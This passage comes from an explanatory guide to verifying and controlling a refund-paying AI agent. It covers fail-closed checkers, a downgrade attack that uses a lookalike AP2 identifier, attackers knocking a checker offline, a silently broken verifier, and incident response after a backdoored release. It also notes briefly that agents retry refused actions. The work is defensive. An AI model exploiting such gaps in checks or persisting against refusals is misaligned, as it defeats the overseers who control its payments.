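The payment company would pay only if the digest is on its list of approved compositions. The policy version matters because the rules may change. Similarly, Oswal and Cadeddu's records identify which version of the definition applied to a type of action, such as sending an email, since the definition can change while the action's name stays the same. The binding is only as trustworthy as the measurement it relies on. The digest also wouldn't change if a merchant or customer gave an approved agent false information.

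### When the checker gives no answer

A check can pass, fail or give no result, for example because the checker is offline. If there is no result, the shop can refuse the refund, which engineers call failing closed, or pay it anyway, which they call failing open.

Oswal and Cadeddu chose to refuse. They argue that a control that fails open works only when nothing is wrong, which is when it matters least. They concede that when the checker goes down, every agent that depends on it goes down too, so the checker must be as reliable as the most critical of those agents. A checker that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. At 40 refunds an hour, the shop would delay about 29 refunds a month. Most customers would hardly notice, but the same rule could be dangerous for an agent that dispatches ambulances.

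The averages also depend on outages happening by chance. If the shop fails open, an attacker who can't defeat the check may be able to knock the checker offline and choose when the agent runs unchecked. Another of Aviv and colleagues' attacks exploits a lenient fallback. When a shopping agent looks for a merchant, an attacker answers first and advertises support for AP2 under an identifier that differs from the official one by one character. The agent accepts the near match, and the transaction silently falls back to the older version of AP2, which lacks some protection against replayed payments. They propose dropping the transaction instead.

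Between these extremes, the shop could let the agent keep paying refunds of up to €20 during an outage, with a total limit of €500, and queue the rest for a supervisor. The shop then can't lose more than €500 to an altered agent, provided the payment company enforces both limits. If one model test suggests a change but could be a false alarm, the shop can apply the same limits while it runs more tests, instead of stopping all refunds.

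Oswal and Cadeddu found that an agent tends to retry harder when an action is refused, whereas a person reads the error and stops. They therefore keep one database row for each kind of refused action rather than one per attempt, so that an agent stuck in a loop can't fill the database.

Red Hat's audit mode lets teams introduce verification gradually. It evaluates every signed agent card and records failures but blocks nothing, so a team can see what would break before it turns on enforcement. The refund agent could start this way too, as long as somebody sets a date for ending the trial, because the check fails open until enforcement is on.

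A broken checker is more dangerous if it appears to work. Oswal and Cadeddu's verifier reported that it was ready for fifty days while verifying nothing. If it was meant to run every hour, it should have produced 1,200 results in that time. They also found a catalogue of alerts that no program evaluated and a readiness check that could never report a problem.

The shop can guard against such faults by treating a check as failed if its result is missing or outdated, or if it covered zero parts. It can also test the checker daily with a deliberately altered composition and raise an alarm if the checker passes it.

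### What to do after a mismatch

Some mismatches have a simple explanation, such as a tag that the shop's own pipeline moved an hour ago. If there is no such explanation, the shop should assume an attack until it knows better, and work in this order:

1. **Stop the agent's authority.** The shop switches off the agent's permission to pay. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the permission service reads a kill switch before every action, so the next refund fails even though the agent's certificate is still valid. The switch must be outside the agent's server, where an intruder can't reverse it.
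2. **Preserve the evidence.** The shop copies the container's files, its memory and its logs before anyone restarts it, because a restart can destroy the traces. It also saves the current prompt, tool definitions and model replies, which may change again within minutes.
3. **Identify what changed.** The shop compares the saved parts with the approved record, line by line, from a clean machine.
4. **Restore an approved composition.** The shop starts a fresh copy from its stored image, lockfile, prompt and settings, and runs the usual checks before the agent may pay anything.
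5. **Replace the credentials.** The shop revokes every key and password that the altered agent could have read, and issues new ones to the restored copy only.
6. **Approve legitimate updates afresh.** If the change was a wanted update, it goes through the provenance check and the behavioural tests like any other.

The first and fifth steps overlap. The shop should revoke the old credentials as soon as it can. It should give new ones only to a clean system, since malware that stole the old credentials would steal the new ones too.

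Restoring the old software doesn't lock out an attacker who has stolen login keys. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the backdoored LiteLLM release also took the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. A shop that returned to a clean version would pass every composition check, but the attacker could still log in from her own computer. The hourly expiry of SPIRE's certificates might not stop her either. Vega warns that someone who compromises the SPIRE server's database can register her own programs, which would then receive new certificates. The shop should look for accounts, keys and registrations created since the change, and check the refunds the agent paid in that time.

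Replacing keys can also damage evidence. Aviv and colleagues point out that a verifier may no longer be able to check old signatures if nobody recorded which keys were trusted at the time. The shop should therefore revoke old signing keys but keep their public halves and certificates.

The shop may not be able to complete step 4, because even with a complete record it can't restore a model that its provider has retired or a payment server that another company has updated. Combining the old image and prompt with the new model or server creates a composition that nobody has approved. The agent should run with tighter limits until that composition passes its own tests.

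Step 6 is easy to do badly, because the quickest way to silence an alarm that turns out to be harmless is to copy the current digest into the approved record. If the update also contained something unexpected, the shop has approved that too. Somebody should explain every line that differs before the new digest goes into the record. The shop can then retire the old digest so that nobody restores a version with a known vulnerability.

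### When several parts changed at once

Step 3 shows which parts changed, but not which change caused a problem. Suppose that in one week the shop edits the prompt and rebuilds the image with newer packages, and the provider moves the model alias. The share of wrong refunds then rises from 2% to 4%. Any of the three changes could be the cause, or two of them might cause harm only in combination.

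Three parts that can each be old or new make 2³ = 8 combinations. The shop needs about 1,140 test cases per combination to have an 80% chance of telling a 4% error rate from a 2% one at the usual 5% significance level. Testing all eight would take about 9,100 test cases, each with a known correct answer.

Once the provider retires the old model, the shop can test only the four combinations that include the new one. If the errors continue after the shop restores the old prompt and packages, the new model is the most likely cause, although different customers or an unrecorded change could also explain them. If restoring the old prompt fixes the problem, the shop still won't know whether the new prompt causes errors with any model or only with the new one, because it can no longer test that prompt with the old model.

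The shop can make attribution much easier by releasing its own changes on different days and waiting for enough refunds in between. It can't control when the provider changes its servers, but if it requests a fixed snapshot instead of an alias, it can choose when to move to a new model, as long as it does so before the provider retires the old one.
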